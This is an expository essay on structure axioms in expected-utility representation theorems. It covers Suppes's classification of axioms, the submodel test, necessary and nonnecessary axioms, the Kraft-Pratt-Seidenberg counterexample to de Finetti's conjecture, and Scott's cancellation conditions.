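# Structure axioms in representation theorems for expected utility

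## What does a representation theorem say?

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they ought to choose. Its standard rule for choice under uncertainty is to choose an option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone who can walk to an appointment and arrive a little late, or take a bus. Walking has a value of −1 whatever the traffic. The bus has a value of 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic. If light and heavy traffic are equally probable, the bus has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½, which is higher than −1, so the agent should take the bus. If the probability of heavy traffic is above two thirds, walking is better.

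The calculation needs probabilities and utilities, but few people have a number like −2 in mind when they think about traffic. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* distinguishes naive versions of decision theory, which take these numbers as given, from the standard version, which takes rational preference as given and constructs the numbers from it. The construction relies on a representation theorem, which shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, then there are probabilities and utilities such that the agent ranks options by their expected utility.

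Frank Ramsey outlined a result of this kind in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one in 1944 for gambles with known probabilities, and in 1954 Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Ethan Bolker proved another in the 1960s for a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Some of the axioms in these theorems require preferences to be consistent, while others, the structure axioms, require the set of things being ranked to be rich enough.

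### Preferences and what they range over

A prospect is anything an agent can rank as better or worse. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, prospects are lotteries, such as a ¾ chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a ¼ chance of one in Amsterdam. In Savage's, they are acts, such as going for a stroll without an umbrella, which leaves the agent miserable if it rains and comfortable if it does not. In Jeffrey's theory, they are propositions, such as the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. The domain is the set of prospects over which a theorem assumes preferences. It may contain only three holidays, in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, or all of the infinitely many lotteries with those holidays as prizes.

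The basic relation is weak preference, which is used to define strict preference and indifference. An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when she ranks A at least as high as B. For example, a traveller weakly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok if she would be at least as happy with a holiday in Cardiff. An agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, as when the traveller would be happier with Cardiff. She is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) when both hold, as when the traveller would be equally happy with either city.

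That leaves one more possibility, in which neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds and the agent has no ranking of the pair at all. Completeness is the condition that this never happens: for any two prospects in the domain, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* offers a pair that might well defeat it, two more people in the world learning to read against two more people living to sixty. (Bradley denies that rationality demands completeness, a dispute that needs its own treatment.)

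It is easy to mistake an inability to rank two options for indifference between them. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, describes someone allocating funds who thinks $1,000 is about right and likes an allocation less the further it is from that figure in either direction. She prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between $950 and $1,080, or between $955 and $1,080. If she valued $1,080 exactly as much as $950, she should prefer $955 to $1,080, and she does not. Fishburn starts from strict preference and defines indifference as its absence, so he treats the example as intransitive indifference. If we start from weak preference, we can instead describe it as a failure of completeness.

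Transitivity is the condition that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A traveller who ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, must rank Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam.

Theorems that derive probabilities from preferences assign those probabilities to the members of a Boolean algebra, which is a collection of events or propositions that contains the "and", "or" and "not" combinations of its members. The smallest Boolean algebra that includes "it rains" has four members: "it rains", "it does not rain", "it rains or it does not" and the contradiction "it rains and it does not". A probability function assigns each member a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the certain proposition. The numbers for two incompatible propositions must add up to the number for their disjunction.

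### Existence, uniqueness and direction

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give a template that fits most of the results. If an agent's preferences obey a set of constraints C, then there are a probability function p and a utility function u such that the agent's ranking coincides with the ranking by expected utility. For Savage's acts, where the act A has the outcome A(s) in state of the world s, and with finitely many states, the formula is

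EU(A) = Σ p(s) · u(A(s)),

with the sum running over the states, and the pair (p, u) represents the agent's preferences when

A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B)

for every A and B in the domain. In a theorem about lotteries the probabilities are already part of the prospects, so only u remains to be found.

The template contains two claims, and one can hold without the other. The existence claim is that at least one suitable pair of functions exists, and the uniqueness claim is about how many such pairs there are and how they differ. Meacham and Weisberg write for convenience as if there were exactly one pair, but explain in a footnote that the standard theorems fix p completely and u only up to a linear transformation. Any function a·u + b, with a positive, represents the agent's preferences as well as u does. The preferences therefore don't determine the zero or the unit of the utility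 scale, just as the facts about heat don't determine whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Uniqueness can also be much weaker than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences that satisfy all of Bolker's axioms may have two representations whose probability functions disagree about which of two propositions is more probable. In that case a representation exists, but the agent's beliefs can't be inferred from her preferences.

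A representation theorem may show that the axioms imply a representation without showing that a representation implies the axioms. Transitivity is one axiom that a representation does imply. The relation "at least as great as" is transitive among numbers, so any agent whose ranking matches a ranking of numbers has transitive preferences. An agent who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A therefore has no representation of any kind, since u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A) is impossible. But if an axiom does *not* follow from the representation, an agent can violate it and still maximise expected utility.

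This can be easy to miss when a theorem is stated with "if and only if". In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility function represents those preferences as maximising expected utility. But this equivalence holds only if the set of lotteries contains every lottery whose prizes are themselves members of the set. That assumption about the domain is part of the theorem's set-up, and the equivalence gives no reason to accept it.

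### The simplest case: a finite ranking

Before probabilities enter, there is a representation theorem that needs almost nothing. Let the domain S be any finite set of prospects. Then there is a function u with

A ≽ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B)

exactly when the agent's preferences over S are complete and transitive. Such a u is an ordinal utility function, because its numbers carry information only about order.

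One can build u by counting. Let u(A) be the number of prospects in S that A weakly beats, including A itself. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok and Dublin level, and Amsterdam last. Cardiff weakly beats all four and gets 4. Bangkok and Dublin each weakly beat Bangkok, Dublin and Amsterdam, so each gets 3. Amsterdam weakly beats only itself and gets 1.

Counting always orders the prospects just as the agent does. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A weakly beats everything that B weakly beats, so A's count is at least as high as B's. If A ≽ B fails, then completeness gives B ≽ A, and by transitivity B weakly beats everything that A does. B also weakly beats itself (by completeness applied to B and B), whereas A does not weakly beat B, so B's count is higher by at least one. Conversely, any preference relation that can be represented by real numbers in this way is complete and transitive,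 because any two real numbers are comparable and their order is transitive.

The argument requires completeness. Suppose someone cannot rank a career as a dancer against a career as a doctor in a remote region, and these are the only two options in the domain. Each career is weakly preferred only to itself, so each is assigned 1, and the equal numbers wrongly indicate indifference. No other assignment would work, because any two numbers are either equal, which indicates indifference, or unequal, which indicates a preference.

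The theorem requires no structure in the domain, so it applies to any finite set of prospects, even unrelated ones. Fishburn proves that the result also holds for infinitely many prospects if they can be put in a numbered list. He goes down the list and places each new prospect relative to those already placed: above them all, below them all, or at the first available fraction in the gap where it belongs. The result can fail for larger infinities, which arise even in simple cases. Dean (2015) points out in *Choice, Preferences and Utility* that two prizes are enough to generate uncountably many lotteries.

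### Why order is not enough for expectations

Ordinal utilities are easy to obtain, but they are not enough for expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this using four prospects with ordinal utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5, and two even-chance gambles, one between the prospects at 2 and 4 and the other between those at 0 and 5.

| | Gamble between the second and third prospects | Gamble between the lowest and highest prospects |
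|---|---|---|
| Utilities 0, 2, 4, 5 | (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 | (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5 |
| Utilities 0, 2, 4, 10 | (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 |

Raising the top number from 5 to 10 doesn't change the order of the four prospects, so the second assignment represents the agent's ranking as well as the first. But the other gamble now has the higher average. The ranking of the four prospects therefore doesn't determine which gamble has the greater expected utility, because that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

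The missing information is how far the best prospect lies above the next, compared with the other gaps. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, got this information by adding prospects. Suppose the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is ¾, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its value must then be ¾ if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 if they are 1 and 5. The second scale is four times the first plus one, so the two differ only in their zero and unit. Such changes cannot reverse a comparison of averages, because they stretch and shift every average in the same way.

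The method presupposes that the traveller evaluates lotteries by their expected utility, and the further axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem ensure that she does. It also requires her to rank more prospects. Ranking the three holidays was enough for an ordinal utility function, but to measure where Bangkok falls between the other two, she must also rank lotteries, including one that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok.

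### What people want from these theorems

Theorists have used representation theorems for two purposes. The first is measurement. "Utility" and "degree of belief" seem to name quantities that nobody can observe, and a theorem that ties them to preferences is meant to give them a definite meaning. *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018) connects the appeal of this approach in economics to the philosophy of science of the early twentieth century, which required that theoretical terms be related to observable data. The approach also has some intuitive support. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than win the same prize on tails, and does not otherwise care how the coin lands, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage used this observation to define comparative belief, and his axioms then yield exact probabilities.

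The second use is justification. Many people who are told to maximise a function, especially where values or emotions are at stake, will suspect that the approach is too mathematical. Gilboa and colleagues observe that the same people may readily accept simple axioms, and that a theorem can then show them that doing so amounts to accepting the maximisation. The argument's first premise is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and its second is that preferences which satisfy the axioms have an expected-utility representation. The theorem proves the second premise, but the first needs separate support. For transitivity, the traditional support is the money pump. An agent who weakly prefers B to A and C to B, but strictly prefers A to C, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back, so she ends up with A again but less money.

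Meacham and Weisberg reject both uses, and whether either succeeds depends partly on what a theorem assumes about its domain. The money pump suggests a difficulty for the second use. It is an argument against having conflicting preferences, and it gives nobody a reason to form preferences about gambles they will never think about.

Representation theorems for expected utility assume that the agent ranks far more prospects than anyone ever considers. In Savage's theorem, these include acts that nobody could perform. Yet an agent who ranks only a few prospects can rank them all by expected utility, so maximising expected utility does not seem to require ranking any others.

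## What makes an axiom a structure axiom?

The philosopher Patrick Suppes gave an example of an agent who ranks only a few prospects and still ranks them by expected utility. Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, describes a bread distributor who must place his order by ten o'clock the evening before delivery. Grocers buy less bread when it rains, so he can sell at most 700 loaves on a rainy day but 900 on a dry one. He has three options, with these profits:

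| | Order 700 loaves | Order 800 loaves | Order 900 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |

Suppose that his utility for each outcome equals the profit in dollars, and let p be his probability for rain. Then 700 loaves have an expected utility of 21, 800 loaves have 19p + 24(1 − p) = 24 − 5p, and 900 loaves have 17p + 26.5(1 − p) = 26.5 − 9.5p. Ordering 800 beats ordering 700 if p is below 0.6, and it beats ordering 900 if p is above 2.5/4.5, or about 0.556. So 800 loaves is the best order only if the chance of rain lies between 0.556 and 0.6. The other two orders tie when p is about 0.579, which gives four possible rankings (ignoring ties):

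| Probability of rain | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.556 | 900, 800, 700 |
| 0.556 to 0.579 | 800, 900, 700 |
| 0.579 to 0.6 | 800, 700, 900 |
| Above 0.6 | 700, 800, 900 |

Whatever the distributor's probability for rain is, his ranking is complete and transitive and matches expected utility. But we can infer only a range for the probability from the ranking. If he ranks 800 first, then 700, then 900, his probability could be 0.58 or 0.59, and he has no other preferences we could use to determine which.

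Even that range depends on our knowing his utilities. Suppose instead that a profit of $17 would ruin him, with a utility of −100, and that $19 is almost as good to him as $21, with a utility of 20.9. The utility of each other profit still equals its dollar amount. He then ranks 800 first, 700 second and 900 last whether his probability for rain is 0.1 or 0.9. So a representation of his preferences exists, but it is far from unique.

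### How Suppes sorts the axioms

Suppes proved a representation theorem of his own, and the distributor violates some of its axioms. The theorem is about decisions, which are the same as Savage's acts. Each yields a consequence in every state of the world. The agent also ranks fifty-fifty gambles between decisions, such as tossing a fair coin to choose between 700 and 900 loaves.

Suppes counts six of his eleven axioms as pure rationality axioms, which any rational and reflective person should satisfy. Two are completeness and transitivity. A third is indifference about which decision goes with heads and which with tails. The fourth is a substitution condition, which requires that the agent weakly prefer f to g exactly when she weakly prefers a gamble between f and h to a gamble between g and h. The fifth allows two preferences between gambles to be combined, as explained below using the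 arithmetic of utilities. The sixth is dominance, which requires the agent to weakly prefer a gamble that is at least as good as another in every state.

Three more are pure structure axioms, which in Suppes's view have little directly to do with rationality:

- For every consequence there is a constant act, which yields that consequence in every state.
- For any two decisions there is a decision at least as good as both of them in every state.
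- For any two decisions there is a decision whose consequence in every state is halfway in value between theirs.

The distributor violates all three. Ordering 700 loaves is a constant act, since it earns $21 in any weather, but no order earns $24 in any weather. No order does as well as 700 loaves in the rain and as well as 900 when it is dry. A decision halfway between ordering 700 and ordering 900 would earn $19 in the rain and $23.75 when it is dry. Ordering 800 comes close, but it earns 25 cents too much when it is dry.

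If an agent strictly prefers one decision to another, the halfway axiom and some of the other axioms together imply that there are infinitely many decisions. Adding one more decision is not enough, because the axiom would then require a halfway decision between the new one and each of the others, and so on without end.

Suppes is reluctant to call the distributor irrational just because the distributor has too few decisions available. He prefers to say that the theory doesn't apply, so we cannot use it to determine whether the distributor is choosing by expected utility. Suppes calls an axiom a structure axiom if it limits the situations in which we can use the theory. He adds that such an axiom is usually a claim that something exists.

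The remaining two axioms are harder to classify. One, the halfway axiom, requires certain decisions of intermediate value to exist, and Suppes calls it a blemish and a technical structure axiom. The other, his Archimedean axiom, requires that if we halve a large gap in value often enough, we eventually reach a decision that leaves a gap no bigger than any given small one. This is possible only if there are halfway decisions, and the distributor has none. Suppes therefore regards the Archimedean axiom as a structure axiom when the halfway axiom is absent, but as a rationality axiom when the theorem assumes both.

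Suppes also classifies two of Savage's seven axioms, P5 and P6, as structural. P5 rules out indifference between all consequences. An agent who is indifferent between everything can still be consistent, and a constant utility function represents her preferences. But every probability function then fits those preferences equally well, so without P5 the probabilities would not be unique.

If the agent considers an event B less probable than an event C, P6 requires that we can divide the states into events so improbable that adding any one of them to B still leaves it less probable than C. This implies that there are infinitely many states, but the distributor has only two. It would be odd to criticise him for having too few states, in the way we can criticise someone for having cyclic preferences.

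Theorists have some choice about which structure to assume. Savage's P6 requires infinitely many states, whereas Suppes's halfway axiom allows any number of states but requires infinitely many decisions. To show that having infinitely many decisions is sometimes realistic, Suppes describes a man who can buy any fraction of a pound of grapes, up to three pounds, when the grapes may be green, ripe or rotten. If the value of his purchase is proportional to its weight in each of these three states, buying one pound is halfway between buying none and buying two. His purchases do not include the constant acts, though, so these must still be added.

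### Deleting prospects

The description "by and large, a claim that something exists" is only a rough guide, and Suppes (1960), in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, replaced it with a formal test. Deleting some acts from a set, while keeping the agent's preferences among the rest, gives a submodel. An axiom is pure if, whenever it holds for a set of acts and a preference relation over them, it also holds in every submodel.

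Transitivity is pure. If three acts in the submodel violated it, they would also violate it in the original set. Completeness is also pure, since an agent who can compare any two acts in a set can compare any two in a subset. The halfway axiom fails the test, because we can keep two decisions of unequal value and delete everything between them. P5 fails as well, since we can delete everything except a single act. P6 also fails, because we can keep only "rain" and "no rain" and discard any events that divide them further.

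Whether an axiom is pure can depend on which sets we allow. Suppes considers an axiom that combines completeness and transitivity with the claim that some act is at least as good as every other. If we allow only finite sets, this axiom is pure, because every finite ranking has a top. It isn't pure if we also allow infinite sets, because the fractions from 0 to 1 have a greatest member, but deleting 1 leaves them without one.

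The test also covers a structure axiom that Suppes says is not an existence claim. He and Donald Davidson had proved a theorem for a finite set of consequences in which neighbouring consequences are equally far apart in utility. In *Subjective Expected Utility*, Fishburn explains how to express this without numbers. If c is the next consequence above d, c\* is the next above d\*, and neither pair begins where the other ends, then the agent is indifferent between an even-chance gamble on c and d\* and one on c\* and d. Suppose the consequences have utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The axiom fails if we delete the one at 1, because 2 is then next above 0 but twice as far from it as 4 is from 3. The word "next" arguably hides an existence claim, since the axiom amounts to the claim that either the two gaps are equal or there is a further consequence inside one of them.

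The test is good at detecting axioms that require a rich domain, but passing it does not show that an axiom is a demand of rationality. Davidson and Suppes assume that there are finitely many consequences. This assumption is pure in Suppes's sense, because a finite set stays finite when we delete members, but it concerns only the domain. The axiom that the agent is indifferent between all prospects also survives any deletion, and it is not a demand of rationality either.

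### What a representation entails

Measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent relations such as "heavier than" or "preferred to", classifies axioms differently. In the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*, Krantz, Luce, Suppes and colleagues (1971) distinguish necessary from nonnecessary axioms. An axiom is necessary if it follows from the existence of the representation. For expected utility, we assume that some probabilities and utilities represent the agent's preferences, and ask whether those preferences must then satisfy the axiom.

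The remaining one of Suppes's rationality axioms shows how this works. Write V(f) for the expected utility of a decision f. Suppose the agent weakly prefers a coin toss between f and g to one between f′ and g′, and also weakly prefers a coin toss between h and g′ to one between h′ and g. If her preferences follow expected utility, then

V(f) + V(g) ≥ V(f′) + V(g′)

V(h) + V(g′) ≥ V(h′) + V(g).

When we add the two lines, V(g) and V(g′) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

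V(f) + V(h) ≥ V(f′) + V(h′).

So she must weakly prefer a coin toss between f and h to one between f′ and h′, as the axiom requires. The halfway axiom and P6 don't follow from having a representation, because the distributor has one and violates both. P5 doesn't follow either, because the agent who is indifferent between everything has a representation and violates it.

Fishburn uses "structural" in much the same way, for assumptions that go beyond what the representation requires. He also points out that some of them do not involve preferences. "The set of consequences is finite" concerns only the domain, whereas "the agent strictly prefers something to something else" concerns both the domain and the agent.

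An axiom can be an existence claim and also be necessary, as continuity is. If the traveller from the last section prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, continuity requires some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam to be better than Bangkok and another to be worse. Suppose Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok ¾ and Amsterdam 0. A 0.9 chance of Cardiff is then better than Bangkok, and a 0.5 chance is worse. Whatever the three utilities are, a chance of Cardiff close enough to 1 is better than Bangkok, and a chance close enough to 0 is worse. Continuity therefore follows from the representation, provided that the lotteries are in the domain. If the traveller ranks only the three holidays, there are no lotteries and the axiom fails, although the same three utilities still represent her ranking.

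Suppes noticed the same dependence in his Archimedean axiom. Whether we need continuity also depends on what kind of numbers we want utilities to be. As Fishburn notes, continuity mainly ensures that utilities are ordinary real numbers. Without it, we may need a list of numbers for each prospect to represent an agent's preferences, with the later entries used only to break ties. If we accept such lists as utilities, we no longer need continuity.

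Another example comes from ordinal utility. When a domain has too many prospects to put in a numbered list, completeness and transitivity don't guarantee that numbers can represent the ranking. Luce and Narens (1981) state the further condition needed, which is that the domain has a finite or countable order-dense subset. Roughly, this means we can choose a list of prospects such that, whenever the agent strictly prefers A to B, something on the list is no better than A and no worse than B. This condition shows that an existence claim can pass both tests. Every ranking that numbers can represent satisfies it, and it survives deletion because the prospects we keep can also keep their numbers.

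### Where completeness belongs

In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher James Joyce (1999) counts completeness as structural, saying that Bolker's theorem needs only "two nonnecessary structure axioms – a completeness axiom and a non-atomicity condition". Completeness has so far looked like a rationality axiom, since Suppes lists it as one, it survives deletion, and it follows from the existence of a representation because any two real numbers are comparable. Non-atomicity means that every possible proposition divides into stronger possible ones, so it does for propositions roughly what P6 does for states.

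The table applies each criterion to four axioms. "Representation" here means a single probability function and a single utility function whose expected values match the agent's ranking exactly. The last column gives Joyce's classification for Bolker's theorem. He names only the two structure axioms, and I infer the other two entries because he does not name those axioms.

| Axiom | Does it claim that something exists? | Does it survive deletion? | Does it follow from a representation? | Does Joyce class it as structural? |
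|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Completeness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | No, because we can delete the lotteries | Yes, if the lotteries are in the domain | No |
| Divisibility of states | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The criteria give the same result for transitivity and for the divisibility of states. They differ on completeness, which is pure by Suppes's test but structural according to Joyce.

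Part of the explanation is that Suppes's test removes prospects, and removing a prospect also removes every comparison that involves it. So the test never covers an agent who violates completeness. Such an agent considers two prospects but has no ranking of them, like the person who could not compare a career as a dancer with one as a doctor.

Completeness follows from a representation by a single pair of functions, but Joyce calls it nonnecessary, apparently because he wants a different kind of representation. He assumes complete rankings to simplify his proof, and warns that the full account should use incomplete ones. In a 2005 encyclopedia article, he describes a representation suited to these, which uses a set of pairs instead of a single pair. The agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when A has at least as high an expected utility as B according to every pair in the set. Transitivity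 still follows, because if every pair puts A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then every pair puts A at least as high as C. Completeness does not follow, because one pair may favour the dancer and another the doctor.

The two axioms also differ in what they require of someone with a gap in her preferences. If she weakly prefers A to B and B to C but has not compared A with C, transitivity allows her to fill the gap only by weakly preferring A to C. Completeness requires her to compare the dancer with the doctor but doesn't settle which she should prefer. She can violate completeness without any conflict among her preferences, just as the distributor can have too few states without any such conflict. This is a good reason to group completeness with divisibility, as Joyce does, and to count an axiom as structural if it requires either a rich domain or a fully specified ranking.

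Joyce thinks some structure axioms are more harmless than others. He finds completeness and non-atomicity plausible if we read them as conditions of coherent extendibility. Read this way, they require only that the agent's preferences can be extended to a complete ranking of a rich domain without violating the rationality axioms. The distributor easily meets this requirement, because we can give rain a probability of 0.58, add a spinner that divides each kind of weather as finely as we like, and rank all the resulting acts by expected utility. An agent who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A does not meet it, because adding more preferences cannot remove the cycle.

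Joyce argues that this reading cannot rescue every structure axiom. A theory Fishburn published in 1973 requires what Joyce calls mitigators, acts that can offset any good or bad event. For example, there must be an act that the agent would prefer to perform with an asteroid about to destroy all life on Earth rather than with a thousand years of peace and happiness ahead. Joyce thinks there is no such act. He objects to constant acts on similar grounds, since a reasonable agent may regard them as impossible.

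### Three meanings of "necessary"

Theorists sometimes call structure axioms necessary and sometimes call them nonnecessary, and both descriptions can be correct because the word has three meanings.

In measurement theory, an axiom is necessary if the representation entails it. An axiom that requires a rich domain is not necessary in this sense, because the distributor maximises expected utility with only three options and two states.

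An axiom can also be necessary for a particular proof. Suppes's proof uses the axiom that for any two decisions there is one at least as good as both in every state. He needs it when he approximates real numbers by fractions, because a decision at least as good as all the others involved lets him keep the error small. He says that the theorem may be provable without this axiom, but that he has not found a way. Richness is often necessary in this sense, though the kind varies, since Savage's proof needs infinitely many states and Suppes's does not.

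Finally, an axiom may be necessary for *any* theorem whose other axioms are simple enough. Suppes meant this in 1960 when he wrote that structural axioms are necessary, for fundamental reasons, for deriving expected utility. He and Dana Scott had shown that, even with just two equally probable states, no finite list of axioms of a certain simple kind is enough if none is an existence claim.

Richness comes closest to being necessary in this last sense, with two qualifications. First, the structure need not be rich. Davidson and Suppes instead used a finite set of equally spaced consequences, which Suppes found workable in some controlled experiments but unrealistic in general. Second, the result restricts only simple axioms. Fishburn reports that Marcel Richter found a necessary and sufficient condition for a version of expected utility with finitely many states and consequences. Richter's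 version requires that if one act is preferred to another, it has the higher expected utility, but doesn't require the converse. His condition involves abstract polynomial rings, and Fishburn considers it too complex to have any intuitive appeal. He thinks theorists must choose between simple, convincing axioms and complicated ones that allow for the loose structure of real decisions.

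## Why can the rationality axioms not do the work alone?

The bread distributor ranks his orders by expected utility even though he violates Suppes's structure axioms. But we can't simply drop those axioms and prove a representation theorem from completeness, transitivity and a few other simple consistency demands, because an agent with a small domain can meet all of these demands and still have no expected-utility representation. The standard example is about beliefs, but it is easy to turn into one about preferences.

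### De Finetti's conjecture

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti wanted to base probability on comparative judgements, such as "rain is more likely than snow", which involve no numbers. For events, let A ≽ B mean that the agent considers A at least as likely as B, and A ≻ B that she considers A more likely. A ∪ C is the event that A or C occurs. De Finetti's axioms, in the version given by Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, are these:

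- The ranking of events is complete and transitive.
- Every event is at least as likely as the impossible event.
- The certain event is more likely than the impossible event.
- If C cannot occur together with A or with B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ C.

The last axiom is called additivity. If horse 1 is at least as likely to win a race as horse 2, then "1 or 3 wins" must be at least as likely as "2 or 3 wins". Any ranking that matches a probability function satisfies all four axioms. It satisfies additivity because adding the same probability to both sides of a comparison preserves their order.

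De Finetti at first also assumed as many equally likely auxiliary events as he needed, and used them to derive exact probabilities. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, recounts that de Finetti returned to the subject in 1949, after his friend George Polya argued that numbers should play little part in modelling belief. This time de Finetti left out the auxiliary events and conjectured that, with finitely many states, the axioms guarantee a probability function that ranks the events just as the agent does.

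### Five horses

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved the conjecture in 1959 with an example that has five states. Suppose that five horses run a race and exactly one will win. Let {1, 3} be the event that horse 1 or horse 3 wins, and let p₁ be the probability that horse 1 wins. The agent makes four judgements:

| More likely | Less likely | What a probability function must satisfy |
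|---|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} | p₄ > p₁ + p₃ |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} | p₂ + p₃ > p₁ + p₄ |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} | p₁ + p₅ > p₃ + p₄ |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} | p₁ + p₃ + p₄ > p₂ + p₅ |

Horses 1, 3 and 4 each occur twice on the left and twice on the right, while horses 2 and 5 occur once on each side. When we add the four inequalities, we therefore get

2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅ > 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅,

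which is impossible. The conflict is hard to notice because any three of the judgements are compatible. For instance, if the horses' probabilities are proportional to 50, 102, 70, 121 and 142, the judgements in the first three rows are correct, and only the one in the last row is wrong (241 is less than 244).

To refute the conjecture, we also need a complete ranking of all 32 events that contains these judgements and satisfies the axioms. We can build one by choosing weights that make the relevant events tie and then breaking the ties, as Conder and Slinko (2004) do in *A Counterexample to Fishburn’s Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*. We give the horses weights of 5, 10, 7, 12 and 14, in that order, and rank each event by its total weight. Nine pairs of events tie. Four are the pairs in the table, such as {4} and {1, 3}, which both weigh 12. The other five come from adding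 the same horses to both members of one of those pairs, as with {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. We break the four ties as the table requires, and each of the other five in the same direction as the pair it comes from.

All 32 events are now in a single list, so the ranking is complete and transitive. The impossible event is at the bottom and the certain event is at the top. The ranking is also additive, because adding the same horses to two events changes neither the difference between their weights nor how we break a tie. All of de Finetti's axioms therefore hold, but no probability function matches the ranking.

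Dividing the weights by their total, 48, gives a probability function that never reverses the agent's ranking, although it ties nine pairs that she ranks strictly. Conder and Slinko found that every exception with five states has a near fit of this kind, and so depends on fine distinctions, but that some larger ones do not. They counted rankings without ties, with the order of the single states held fixed. For five states there are 546 such rankings, and 30 of them match no probability function. For six states there are 169,444, of which 45,257 match none, and 5,202 of those do not have even a near fit.

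### From beliefs to preferences

Suppose the traveller, who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, is offered a bet on each of the 32 events. A bet on A sends her to Cardiff if A occurs and to Amsterdam if it does not. She prefers the bet on A to the bet on B exactly when A is higher than B in the list. If a probability function p and a utility function u represented her preferences, the bet on A would have an expected utility of

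u(Amsterdam) + p(A) · (u(Cardiff) − u(Amsterdam)).

The difference in brackets is positive, so p would have to rank the events in the same order as the list. No probability function ranks them that way, so she does not maximise expected utility, whatever probabilities and utilities we assign to her.

Yet her preferences are complete and transitive, and her choice between two bets never depends on the prize in a state where both yield the same one. Of Savage's seven axioms, she violates only P6, which requires endlessly divisible states. She and the bread distributor both satisfy the simple rationality axioms, but only the distributor's preferences have an expected utility representation.

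### Cancellation conditions of every length

In 1964, Dana Scott published a repair that improved on one by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. He kept completeness and the two axioms about the impossible event, but replaced transitivity and additivity with a single scheme. The scheme applies to any two lists of events, A₁, …, Aₙ and B₁, …, Bₙ, such that every state belongs to as many events in one list as in the other. If Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i < n, then Bₙ ≽ Aₙ. The scheme includes one such cancellation condition for every n.

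| Length | Events A₁, …, Aₙ | Events B₁, …, Bₙ | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B ∪ C | B, A ∪ C | If A ≽ B, then A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ C |
| 3 | A, B, C | B, C, A | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| 4 | {4}, {2, 3}, {1, 5}, {1, 3, 4} | {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4}, {2, 5} | {2, 5} ≽ {1, 3, 4}, given the other three judgements |

In the row for length 2, C cannot occur together with A or B. So additivity and transitivity are the short cases in a longer series of conditions. The condition of length 4 rules out the ranking of the horses, because the agent considers {1, 3, 4} more likely than {2, 5}.

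Every ranking that matches a probability function satisfies all the conditions. Each state occurs equally often in both lists, so the probabilities of the events add up to the same total in each list. If every Aᵢ before the last is at least as probable as Bᵢ, then Aₙ cannot be more probable than Bₙ.

The conditions are also sufficient on a finite domain. Each judgement is a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities, as in the table of horses. By a standard result of linear algebra, if a finite system of such inequalities has no solution, we can derive a contradiction by adding some of them together, using some more than once if necessary. Every state occurs equally often on both sides of that sum, so the judgements violate cancellation.

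Removing some states and keeping the ranking of the remaining events cannot create a violation of the conditions, so they pass Suppes's submodel test. Suppes accepts that they are formally adequate axioms of pure rationality for the finite case. In that sense, rationality axioms alone can guarantee a representation on a finite domain, provided that we accept an unlimited number of them.

### Are the long conditions demands of rationality?

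It is much harder to see why a rational agent must satisfy a long cancellation condition than why her judgements must be transitive. Suppes points out that we can check completeness two events at a time and transitivity three at a time, whereas cancellation requires us to check ever longer lists. Fishburn proved that with n states, where n is at least five, we may need to combine at least n − 1 distinct judgements to find a conflict. Conder and Slinko later found rankings over seven states in which the smallest conflicting set contains seven judgements. In his experiments on measuring beliefs, Suppes found the number of comparisons impressive with only ten states, which give 1,024 events.

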